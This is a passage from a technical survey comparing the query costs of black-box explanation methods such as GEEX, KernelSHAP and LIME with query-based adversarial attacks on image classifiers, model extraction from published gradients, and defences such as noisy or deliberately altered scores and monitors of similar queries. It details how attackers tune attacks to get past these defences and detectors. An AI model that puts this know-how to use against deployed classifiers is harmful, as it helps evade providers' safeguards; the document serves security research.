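This is $14.5/m$ for 784 pixels and outputs between 0 and 1, so about 5,800 queries guarantee a standard error of at most 0.05 for each pixel. The same guarantee takes about 10,500 queries for the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image.

This slow growth is of limited use because the guaranteed error can be much larger than the scores. Shapley values add up to the total change in output, so if 784 pixels share a change of 1, the average score is 0.0013. An error of 0.05 is about 40 times larger. Reducing the guaranteed error to the size of the average score would take about 8.9 million queries. A bound on the error of each score is also little help in judging whether the estimator ranks the pixels correctly.

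In sampling over random feature orders, one order of 784 pixels takes 785 queries and gives one marginal contribution per pixel, so the variance after $m$ queries is about $785/m$ times the variance of a single contribution. The sample-reuse bound is lower than this only if a pixel's contribution typically varies by more than about 14% of the largest output. That is a lot for a single pixel, but superpixels or words could easily reach it.

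Thies and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting decision trees to the queries. They compute the trees' Shapley values exactly and use the sample-reuse estimator only for the difference between the trees and the real model, which is usually much smaller than the real model's output. They explained one image-text model, SigLIP-2, with 2,048 queries. The variance bound does not strictly cover the full method, because they use the same queries to fit the trees and to correct them.

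Their method also estimates interactions, which measure the joint effect of a group of features beyond their separate effects. For groups of $k \ge 2$ features, the variance bound grows in proportion to $M^{k-1}$ instead of $\ln M$. In their experiments, the correction often worsened estimates for larger groups, and they recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

KernelSHAP, the most widely used estimator, went without a proved bound for much longer. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025), Chen, Seshadri and colleagues give what they believe are the first theoretical guarantees for KernelSHAP. Their theorems hold for finite numbers of samples and cover a family of related estimators that sample masks with or without replacement. In tests on decision trees, where exact Shapley values are available for comparison, Chen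 and colleagues obtained low errors with modest sample sizes. *Provably Adaptive Linear Approximation for the Shapley Value and Beyond* (2026) gives tighter query bounds for existing unbiased estimators and studies how well such methods can do when memory can grow only in proportion to the number of features.

An unbiased estimator is not necessarily more accurate at a given budget. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee derived an unbiased version of KernelSHAP and found that the original had negligible bias and much lower variance. They also showed how to detect when the estimates have converged, so a user can stop at a chosen level of uncertainty instead of fixing the number of queries in advance.

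### Explainers trained once

Another way to save queries is to train a separate network that takes an input and returns its attributions. Each explanation then takes one pass through that network and no queries to the model. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) introduced one such network, SimSHAP, which is trained to minimise the squared distance between its output $h(x)$ and estimated Shapley values $\hat\phi(x)$ for many training inputs.

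The training estimates can be rough if they are unbiased. For a fixed input, the expected squared distance splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - \hat\phi(x)\|^2 = \|h(x) - \phi(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(x) - \phi(x)\|^2$$

The explainer cannot affect the second part, so it does best by returning the true values $\phi(x)$. Noise in the estimates averages out over the training set, but the explainer would learn any bias in them. An unbiased estimator therefore has a practical advantage here that it may lack when explaining a single input. The SimSHAP paper reports accuracy comparable to that of conventional methods, with explanations that are orders of magnitude faster.

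In *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2025), Pan, Moniz and Chawla train an explainer, FEX, without using estimated Shapley values as targets. FEX represents an attribution as a probability distribution and learns it with policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning technique. Policy gradients use the same log-derivative trick as NES, but FEX uses it to estimate a gradient for the explainer's parameters instead of the input.

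Training an explainer moves the queries to an earlier stage, much as Papernot and colleagues did when they trained a substitute model to attack thousands of images. If labelling each of 20,000 training inputs took 500 queries, the total would be 10 million, as many as 2,000 GEEX explanations use at 5,000 queries each. The explainer would then save queries only if its owner needed more than 2,000 explanations. If the model changes, the explainer may need new training data. It may also be wrong about inputs unlike those it trained on, and its owner can discover this only by querying the model again.

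## The query budgets of attacks and explanations compared

Researchers have used the paired random-direction estimator to attack Inception v3 and to explain its predictions. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues' untargeted NES attack averaged 1,735 queries per success under an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Cai and Wunder gave GEEX 5,000 queries per explanation.

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that an explanation needs about three times as many queries as an attack. The 1,735 is a measured result, because the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. Cai and Wunder chose the 5,000 in advance and used it for 784-pixel digits as well as for photographs.

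| | NES attack | GEEX explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Any wrong label within the perturbation limit | A score for every input value |
| Queries | 1,735 on average over successes; 3,570 if each failure counts as 10,000 | 5,000 for every image |
| Smoothing radius | 0.001 in the original NES attack | 0.3 |
| Points queried | 100 queries around each of about 17 images on the attack's path | Thousands of points between a blurred copy and the image |
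| Stopping rule | The label changes, or 10,000 queries | The budget runs out |
| Accuracy needed | A direction slightly better than random at each step | Enough to rank the pixels |

### What the same number of queries buys

The cosine formula for random directions, $\sqrt{q/(d+q-1)}$, lets us compare the two budgets on one scale. The figures below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every slope is exact, that all queries surround a single point, and that each pixel value is a separate feature. The last column also assumes that the entries of the gradient and the estimate are normally distributed. It shows the percentage of values in the estimate's top tenth that are also in the true top tenth. Guessing would give 10%.

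| Model | Pairs | Queries | Cosine with the gradient | Top tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, 268,203 values | 867 | 1,734 | 0.06 | 12% |
| | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 13% |
| | 89,400 | 178,800 | 0.50 | 32% |
| MNIST, 784 values | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.87 | 65% |

Reaching 0.87 on Inception v3 would take about 1.7 million queries, or roughly $4,100 at the image-moderation price of $2.40 per 1,000.

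This pattern matches GEEX's deletion scores, which were level with those of Integrated Gradients on MNIST and lower on Inception v3. But GEEX did much better than random deletion on Inception v3, which is surprising for a cosine of 0.10. Mask smoothing could raise the cosine to as much as 0.23, and the factor $x - x'$ may also account for part of the deletion score. A deletion test also removes thousands of pixels together, so a good result does not show that any particular pixel's score is right.

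### A useful direction or a reliable ranking

An attack adds up the effects of changing all the pixels, so under an $\ell_\infty$ limit its gradient estimate for each pixel only needs to be slightly better than chance. An explanation presents the estimates individually, so their errors do not cancel.

With GEEX's 2,500 pairs, a typical gradient entry on Inception v3 is a tenth as large as the sampling noise. For the entry to be twice as large as the noise would take about $4d$ pairs, or just over a million.

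*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) applies the same estimator to text-recognition systems and describes its $2q$ queries per step as independent of the input dimension. That is correct for the number of queries, but the cosine between the estimated and true gradients still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. A coarse gradient is often enough for an attack. For explanations, however, Zhang and colleagues warn that high variance on large images can lead to "vastly inconsistent attribution conclusions".

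An explainer needs fewer queries if a few features dominate. A value whose gradient entry is ten times the typical size needs a hundredth as many queries for the same ratio, so about 11,000 pairs would be enough to identify it on Inception v3. But Ilyas and colleagues found that this model's gradients were not sparse, so an explainer cannot rely on a few dominant features for photographs. Sparse gradients are more plausible for text or tables, where a decision may depend on a few words or columns.

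### Knowing when to stop

An attacker can use one query to check whether an image has fooled the model. The attack can therefore use few queries on easy images and more on hard ones, and a poor gradient estimate does no harm if the next step compensates for it.

No single output can confirm that an explainer's scores are accurate. Checking completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, takes only two queries. But passing provides little evidence that the individual scores are accurate, because almost any map passes once it is multiplied by a suitable constant.

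Repeating the explanation with new random directions gives better evidence. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of $c$ with the gradient, the cosine between them is about $c^2$, because their errors are unrelated. With 2,500 pairs each, two estimates would have a cosine of 0.76 for an MNIST digit and 0.01 for Inception v3. Someone comparing the two Inception maps would see that they are mostly noise.

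The comparison need not use extra queries. The explainer can split the budget in half, compute an estimate from each half, compare them, and then average them. If the halves have a cosine of $r$, the average has a cosine with the gradient of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}.$$

For MNIST, halves of 1,250 pairs give $r = 0.61$, and the formula then gives the 0.87 in the table. The comparison should use the gradient estimates before GEEX multiplies them by $x - x'$, because both halves share that factor and it could make the finished maps look alike. Even then, the comparison measures only sampling error, so the two halves can match closely when the baseline or smoothing radius is badly chosen.

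GEEX's reusable masks can conceal sampling error. Applying the same set of masks to the same image again produces identical model outputs and an identical explanation, so the explanation looks stable even though it still contains the error. Only a fresh set of masks would reveal the error.

Covert and Lee's convergence test for KernelSHAP is closer to an attack's stopping rule, but the user still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept, whereas the attacker's goal determines when an attack stops.

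### What a wrong prior costs

An attacker who relies on a misleading surrogate wastes queries, which may be why P-RGF did worse than plain NES on MNIST. But the attacker can see that the label has not changed and give up on the surrogate.

A surrogate can mislead an explainer without any such signal. Suppose its gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient of Inception v3, and 2,500 pairs of queries give an estimate with a cosine of 0.10. The best weighted average of the two has a cosine of 0.32, so adding the surrogate more than triples the accuracy. But the best weights are proportional to the two cosines, so the surrogate accounts for

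$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.096^2} \approx 91\%$$

of the squared length of the result. The map is closer to the truth than the measurements alone, yet it mostly describes the surrogate.

This matters most when the queried model has an unusual fault. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier relied on snow in the background. If the surrogate recognised wolves by their faces, the combined map could highlight the face and hide the error a user would want the explanation to reveal.

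An explainer can use a surrogate more safely by measuring only how the target differs from it, much as Thies and colleagues did with decision trees. The explainer scales the surrogate's gradient, uses queries to estimate the gap between it and the target's gradient $g$, and adds that estimate to the scaled gradient, so the surrogate's errors cancel on average. With the best scaling, the squared length of the gap is $(1-\alpha^2)\|g\|_2^2$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The same accuracy therefore takes a fraction $1-\alpha^2$ of the queries needed without the surrogate.

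With a cosine of 0.3, this saves only 9% of the queries. Halving them would require a cosine of 0.71. For an attacker using 50 random directions per step, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 would be so much better than the measurements that P-RGF would use only the surrogate.

### When an explanation costs less than an attack

Explaining Inception v3 takes many queries because the explainer scores every pixel value. If it instead divides the image into 50 groups of pixels, it can measure the effect of removing each group with 51 queries, one for the whole image and one for each removal. This is far fewer than the NES attack's 1,735. Measuring slopes along random combinations of the groups would take 312 queries, in 156 pairs, to reach the cosine of 0.87 that GEEX's budget allows on MNIST.

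Removing one group at a time misses interactions between groups, so practical methods use more queries. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) states that LIME and Shapley methods need a large number of queries and gives 1,000 as an example, which is still below the NES average. KernelSHAP used 64 queries per feature in the digit experiment, which would come to 3,200 queries for 50 groups.

Guaranteeing a given accuracy takes more queries. Suppose the 50 Shapley values add up to 1, so that their average is 0.02. The variance bound that Thies and colleagues proved for their sample-reuse estimator guarantees a standard error at or below that average with about 23,000 queries. The corresponding number for 784 separate pixels was 8.9 million. The bound covers the worst case, and an ordinary model may need far fewer queries.

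Whether an explanation needs more queries than an attack depends on how finely the explanation divides the input and on which attack it is compared with. A 50-group explanation with 1,000 queries uses fewer than the average NES attack and far fewer than the targeted NES attack, which has a median of 11,550. But it uses more than four times as many as Square Attack, which averaged 221 queries on Inception v3 in Krone and colleagues' tests.

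An attacker who searches over 50 groups may find no adversarial example, while the explainer always gets 50 scores, even if contributions within some groups cancel out.

### Which savings carry over

Pairing works for both uses, and both NES and GEEX rely on it, but it matters more to attackers. For a roughly linear model with output $f$ at the current point, $n$ queries give each entry of the estimate a variance of about

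$$\text{unpaired: } \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{f^2}{\sigma^2} + \|g\|_2^2\right), \qquad \text{paired: } \frac{2\|g\|_2^2}{n}.$$

Pairing reduces the variance when $f$ is larger than $\sigma\|g\|_2$, the typical change in output that the noise causes. At an attacker's radius of 0.001, the noise hardly changes the output, so pairing is essential unless the attacker subtracts $f$ in some other way. At GEEX's radius of 0.3, the change may be as large as the output itself. Pairing then reduces the variance little, though it can still help by cancelling the effects of curvature.

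Orthogonal directions barely help an attacker who uses 50 directions, and they would barely help GEEX on Inception v3. With 2,500 pairs, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.0961 for independent directions and 0.0965 for orthogonal ones. They would help much more on MNIST, where, with exact slopes, 784 orthogonal pairs recover the full gradient in 1,568 queries, while GEEX's 2,500 independent pairs take 5,000 queries and reach a cosine of only 0.87.

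The saving is therefore greatest when the query budget already allows a fairly accurate explanation. Cai and Wunder suggest orthogonal sampling as a possible refinement, because the masks could be reused and the computation spread over many explanations, but they used only mirrored pairs. Berahas and colleagues report that orthogonal sampling improved gradient estimates in reinforcement learning, where researchers use about as many directions as there are parameters. GEEX's strong noise may reduce the benefit, since orthogonal directions recover a gradient exactly only if the model is linear over the distances measured.

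Low-resolution perturbations reduce the number of queries for both attacks and explanations, but the explanations lose detail. With the bandit attack's 6-pixel tiles, 2,500 pairs of queries give an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.50 to the tiled gradient of Inception v3, compared with 0.10 for individual values. An attacker needs only a tiled direction that raises the loss, but an explainer has to consider which details the tiles would blur. In Cai and Wunder's examples, GEEX picked out the texture of a school bus's grille and the contour of a viaduct, while RISE showed diffuse patches.

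Attackers also reuse information from earlier steps, and GEEX's merged sum gives it a similar advantage along its path. Cai and Wunder show that where the model is locally linear, taking one sample at each of $m$ different points is as accurate as taking $m$ samples at one suitably chosen point.

Random search finds adversarial images without scoring the pixels. Explanation methods cannot save queries by skipping this step, because the estimated pixel scores are their output.

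### Explanations as a source of gradients

An attacker may not have to estimate a gradient if the service returns one as an explanation. Successful NES attacks took an average of about 17 steps, each using 100 queries. If the service returned an exact, signed gradient at each step, the same number of steps would take about 17 requests. PGD could need even fewer, since five steps of 0.01 can reach a perturbation limit of 0.05.

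Many published maps are harder for an attacker to use. The plain-gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues show absolute values, so they lack the signs that FGSM and PGD need. An attacker could still use such a map to decide which pixels to test first. Integrated Gradients keeps the signs, and dividing each attribution by $x_i - x'_i$ recovers the gradient averaged along the path from the baseline. That average may differ from the gradient at the image, and where a pixel equals its baseline value, the attribution is zero whatever the gradient is.

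*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) generalises this connection by proving that, for sufficiently smooth models, any attribution that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals the gradient times the input, plus a remainder. How much an attacker learns about the gradient from such an attribution depends on the size of the remainder.

### Copying a model from its gradients

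The best evidence of how many queries an explanation can replace comes from model extraction, in which an attacker builds a copy of the queried model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary queries with requests that return both the output and its gradient.

For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient at any input is $w$, so one request reveals the whole model. Milli and colleagues extended this idea to networks with one hidden layer of $h$ units:

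$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Each unit contributes only on one side of a plane, where $A_i \cdot x$ is positive. These planes divide the input space into cells, and within a cell the gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active units. The attack has three stages:

1. Draw a random line through the input space and use binary search to find two nearby points with different gradients.
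2. Subtract one gradient from the other. If only one plane lies between the points, the difference is $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$ for one unit. If the gradients are $(3, 2, -3)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$, for example, that unit's vector is $(2, 0, -4)$ up to sign.
3. Repeat until all the units have been found, then query the outputs at $2h$ chosen points and solve linear equations for the missing signs.

With high probability, this attack recovers a network that computes the same function in a number of requests proportional to $h \log h$, regardless of the input dimension. The proof requires the vectors $A_i$ to be linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than inputs. An attacker without explanations can run the same attack by replacing each gradient with $d$ finite differences, which multiplies the number of queries by about $d$.

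Practical networks gave lower exchange rates. Milli and colleagues trained copies to match the target's outputs alone, or its outputs and gradients together:

| Target | Requests with gradients | Ordinary queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, MNIST | 1 | 784 | Same as the target |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 10 | 1,000 | 95% |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | About a tenth as many | – | 75% |

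An explanation thus replaced about 100 queries for the small convolutional network and about 10 for the larger ones. A CIFAR-10 gradient contains 3,072 numbers, so training a copy on gradients evidently does not save one query per number. The saving also depended on the copy's architecture. Gradients still reduced the number of queries about tenfold when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18, but hardly helped when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

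Explanations helped an attacker more when the attacker had no suitable images. When Milli and colleagues sent random noise to the convolutional MNIST network, 10 queries that returned gradients produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%. SmoothGrad explanations, which smooth the gradients, helped the attacker practically as much as raw gradients, even with settings chosen to give the best-looking maps.

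### Exact gradients in place of estimates

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) tested published gradients in an attack that otherwise depends on the random-direction estimator. The attacker has no images and trains a generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. Training the generator requires the gradient of that disagreement with respect to the input. The attacker can compute the copy's part by backpropagation but has to estimate the target's part from queries.

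Two earlier attacks, DFME and MAZE, estimated gradients using 1 and 10 random directions per generated image, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the resulting estimates have cosine similarities of about 0.02 and 0.06 with the true gradient. MEGEX instead uses the service's plain-gradient explanation, so its gradient is exact.

For each image used to train the generator, the attacks use five to train the copy, so one round takes 6 queries per batch position with MEGEX, 7 with DFME and 16 with MAZE. The explanation replaces only one of DFME's queries, but the better gradients it provides had a much larger effect on the copy's accuracy. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, MEGEX produced a copy with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for DFME.

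*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) cites slightly different figures for MEGEX: it reached 81.13% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while DFME needed 20 million to reach the same accuracy. At the image-moderation price, explanations would cut the cost from $48,000 to $6,000 if the provider charged nothing extra for them. The true cost of both attacks could be higher, because Miura and colleagues restarted runs in which the copy was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries.

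### What counts as one query

The provider may run the model thousands of times to answer one request for an explanation, so Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count requests or total model evaluations. An explanation map computed only from 5,000 outputs cannot reveal more about the model than those outputs do, whereas a single backward pass can reveal an exact gradient. But if the provider charges for the map as one request, the attacker gets the benefit of 5,000 queries while paying for one.

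That benefit again depends on the number of features. AUTOLYCUS, an attack by Oksuz and colleagues, uses LIME and SHAP scores to choose its next queries. It closely copied a logistic-regression model for breast-cancer data with 100 queries, but pixel-level scores from the same methods were not informative enough to help it copy an image classifier.

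## 2020 to 2026: defences that disturb or monitor queries, and what they do to explanations

A provider can return slightly inaccurate scores with little effect on users who want a label and a rough confidence, but attacks and explanations both depend on differences between scores. Defenders have therefore tried disturbing the scores, as well as watching for the bursts of similar queries that gradient estimation requires. They designed both defences to stop attackers, but the defences also affect anyone who explains a model through the same interface.

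### How noise enters a finite difference

Suppose each returned output contains an independent random error $\xi$ with standard deviation $s$. A paired measurement along a direction $u$ then gives

$$\frac{[f(x+\sigma u)+\xi_1]-[f(x-\sigma u)+\xi_2]}{2\sigma} \approx \nabla f \cdot u + \frac{\xi_1-\xi_2}{2\sigma}.$$

The last term has a standard deviation of $s/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)$. Halving the smoothing radius doubles this error but leaves the slope unchanged, so the error is largest relative to the slope at small radii.

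For Gaussian directions, a typical slope is as large as the gradient's length $\|g\|$. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the error to that slope, so that $\rho^2 = s^2/(2\sigma^2\|g\|^2)$. Repeating the earlier cosine calculation with the extra error gives

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{q}{q + d\,(1+\rho^2)}.$$

When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, the same accuracy therefore takes $1+\rho^2$ times as many queries.

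Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed adding Gaussian noise to every input before classifying it, which takes one line of code. If the noise has standard deviation $\nu$ and the model is roughly linear over that distance, the output error is $s = \nu\|g\|$. The gradient's length then cancels, so $\rho^2 = \nu^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, used bounds on how fast an attack converges and also concluded that the ratio $\nu/\sigma$ determines how well the defence works.

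Byun and colleagues found that input noise of 0.01 changed the loss on CIFAR-10 images by a standard deviation of 0.04 on average. Their loss is the probability of the true class minus the highest other probability, and the two figures imply a gradient length of about 4. For example, if the loss is 0.6 and the slope along some direction is 4, the exact outputs at a radius of 0.001 are 0.604 and 0.596. If the defence adds errors of −0.03 and +0.02, the outputs become 0.574 and 0.616, and the attacker calculates a slope of −21. At a radius of 0.05, the exact outputs are 0.8 and 0.4, and the same errors give a slope of 3.5.

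| Smoothing radius | Typical change between paired outputs | Typical error in that change | Queries needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.057 | 5,001 times |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.057 | 51 times |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.057 | 1.5 times |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.057 | 1.02 times |

### Random noise against attacks

Input noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 87.9% to 10.0%, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5 and 20,000 queries per image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Three of the six were label-only attacks, which work close to the decision boundary, where slight noise can change the label and misdirect a binary search. The success rate of HopSkipJump, one of the three, fell from 99.6% to 8.4%.

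Qin and colleagues objected that such tests overestimate the protection that small noise gives, because they leave out attackers who enlarge their radius. When the radius and the noise were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. This countermeasure is limited because a larger radius also makes the gradient estimate less accurate. On Inception v3, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

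They then tuned each attack to the defence and measured failure rates on ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | NES fails | Bandit attack fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Input noise of 0.05, model fine-tuned on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
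| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and input noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise alone does little to stop Square Attack, probably because each step changes many pixels by the maximum allowed amount, which moves the score more than the noise does.

Attackers can also send each image several times and average the answers. Averaging $M$ answers divides $\rho^2$ by $M$ but takes $M$ times as many queries, so the total number of queries is proportional to $M + \rho^2$. This is never less than $1+\rho^2$, the corresponding figure when the extra queries are used to try new directions instead. Measurements for NES are consistent with this. With noise of 0.02 and a radius of 0.001, NES failed on 76.2% of ImageNet images without averaging and 78.1% when it averaged ten answers within the same budget. Ten times the budget reduced the failures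 only to 69.1%. Averaging helped Square Attack much more, reducing its failures from 35.3% to 17.1% within the same budget. Square Attack is a random search that accepts or rejects each change based on one comparison, so a wrong answer may do more damage there than in NES, which averages over many directions.

Noise also does little against attacks that don't rely on measured slopes. Byun and colleagues found that noise could not stop Subspace Attack, which gets its directions from surrogate models, unless they combined it with adversarial training.

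In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add noise to the network's hidden layers instead of disturbing the input. They report better resistance to both score-based and label-only attacks, with minimal loss of accuracy.

### Scores altered to mislead the search

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed AAA, a defence that replaces random errors with deliberate ones. It changes the margin, defined here as the unnormalised score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. AAA divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the slope within each. As the true margin falls from 5 to 4, the returned margin rises from 1 to 2, so an attacker who is making progress sees the loss getting worse. Positive margins stay positive, so the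 label does not change. AAA also adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, a network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training.

However, attackers can still use a reversed slope. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested an attack that switches between lowering and raising the returned margin whenever it stops making progress. The attack also weakened a second version of AAA, which replaces the sawtooth with a smooth wave to make the defence harder to guess.

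Their own defence, DLD, makes the direction ambiguous. It writes the true margin as $b + r$, where $b$ is a multiple of 6 and $r$ is the remainder, and returns one of two values:

$$b + 1.8 + 0.7r \qquad \text{or} \qquad b + 1.8 - 0.3r$$

The choice alternates between narrow bands of $r$, each 0.12 wide. A true margin of 3.00 becomes 3.90, while 3.06 becomes 0.88. A lower returned margin may therefore mean a better adversarial image or only a different band. Fu and colleagues compared the defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the network RegNet-Y, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The figures are the accuracy that remains after each version of Square Attack:

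| Defence | Standard | Switching direction | Sometimes accepting worse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 6.9% | 61.5% |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 49.8% | 57.6% | 62.5% |
| AAA, reversed slope | 79.9% | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| AAA, smooth wave | 61.7% | 41.5% | 62.6% |
| DLD | 76.4% | 77.7% | 66.3% |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 66.3%. But the attack behind that figure is weak, since it leaves even the undefended model with 61.5% accuracy. A better attack designed against DLD could lower its accuracy further. DLD also does not affect label-only attacks, because it leaves the labels unchanged.

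Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the model's derivatives to choose the false scores. For each query, their defence looks for probabilities close to the true ones whose margin gradient points as far as possible from the true gradient. It keeps the label and adds about 15% to the computing time. With a cap of 1,000 queries, it reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7%. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it reduced the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA reduced it further, to 26.7%.

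The two adaptive attacks reached 40.5% success against AAA but only 30.1% against gradient confusion, less than the standard attack. One of them averages repeated answers, which wastes queries when the defence always gives the same answer. Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to a persistent error in direction, but on ten CIFAR-10 images the average angle between the exposed and true gradients was only 25 to 28 degrees. This is a cosine of about 0.9, far better than an attacker's usual estimate, so the angle alone is unlikely to explain the drop in success. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not establish the cause.

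### Monitoring for similar queries

The second kind of defence records past queries and leaves the scores unchanged. Attackers have to send hundreds of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. In 2019 Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing a short numerical code for each query, computed by a network that gives similar images similar codes. The monitor compares each new code with the stored ones and raises an alarm when too many are close. Blacklight (2020) instead stores hashes, or short fingerprints, of small pieces of each image and counts how many a new query shares with an earlier one. Its developers reported that it detected every attack they tried, often after only a few queries. More recent proposals also examine how each query develops from earlier ones.

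A monitor's detection rate means little without its rate of false alarms. On a service that receives a million ordinary queries a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms daily. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread similar queries over a long period, which forces the provider to store and search a long query history. Attackers who adapted to these monitors have since defeated several of them, including Blacklight.

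### Counting only flagged queries

Some services penalise queries for their content without comparing them to earlier ones. A filter for pornography or malware, for example, may suspend an account that repeatedly submits material the filter recognises. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore separate a small cost $c_0$ for every query from a much larger cost for each query that the classifier labels as bad:

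$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

They measured both counts for label-only attacks on ResNet-50, treating the class to be evaded as the bad one. These are the median queries needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 under $\ell_2$ or 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$, with the unflagged queries calculated as the total minus the flagged ones:

| Attack | Norm | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
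|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 244 | 84 | 328 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_\infty$ | 1,789 | 1,802 | 3,591 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 953 | 799 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 1,528 | 1,345 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 3,843 | 712 | 4,555 |
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 4,975 | 4,756 | 9,731 |

Counting flagged queries does not change the order of these existing attacks, but it narrows some gaps. OPT needs 2.1 times as many total queries as the Boundary Attack, but only 1.3 times as many flagged queries.

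The ranking of the attacks changes when Debenedetti and colleagues redesign them to avoid flagged queries. Their version of OPT needs fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump, although both need fewer queries overall. OPT spends 98% of its queries measuring distances to the boundary, and an attacker can measure a distance with many unflagged queries and a single flagged one. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump mostly check whether a particular image is adversarial, and about half of those queries are flagged, so the improvement that makes Sign-OPT so efficient in total queries is a disadvantage when counting flagged ones.

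Avoiding flagged queries can require many more unflagged ones. The redesigned RayS cuts flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but needs 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The redesigned HopSkipJump cuts flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 under $\ell_2$ and needs 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. At the low end of that range, the 799 unflagged queries in the table would become about 280,000, to avoid between 320 and 420 flagged ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least 660 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues put the threshold at about 1,000 and consider such a ratio realistic where flags lead to account termination.

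Score-based attacks probably do worse on this measure. An untargeted Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so every query before its last one is flagged.

### An honest auditor behind the same defences

Researchers measured how these defences affect attacks, but the effects on LIME, RISE and GEEX have to be inferred from how each explanation method works.

Random noise should barely change GEEX's explanations, since input noise of 0.01 increases its smoothing radius from 0.3 to only $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.3002$. GEEX would also need few extra queries. If its masks typically change the output by 0.1 between paired queries, an output error of 0.04 would require about a third more queries, and larger changes would require fewer extra queries.

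LIME and RISE hide whole regions, so they don't divide the noise by a small radius. With $n$ equally weighted masks that keep each region half the time, output noise with standard deviation $s$ adds a standard error of $2s/\sqrt{n}$ to each LIME coefficient. For $s = 0.04$ and 1,000 queries, this is about 0.0025. If 50 superpixels together change the output by 1, their coefficients average 0.02, about eight times the error.

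Deliberately altered scores are a more serious problem. AAA reverses the slope of the margin, so hiding a helpful superpixel might lower the true margin from 5 to 4 but raise the returned margin from 1 to 2, ignoring AAA's adjustment of the confidence. If the margin stays within one interval under every mask, every LIME coefficient for the margin has the wrong sign, and extra queries would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong signs.

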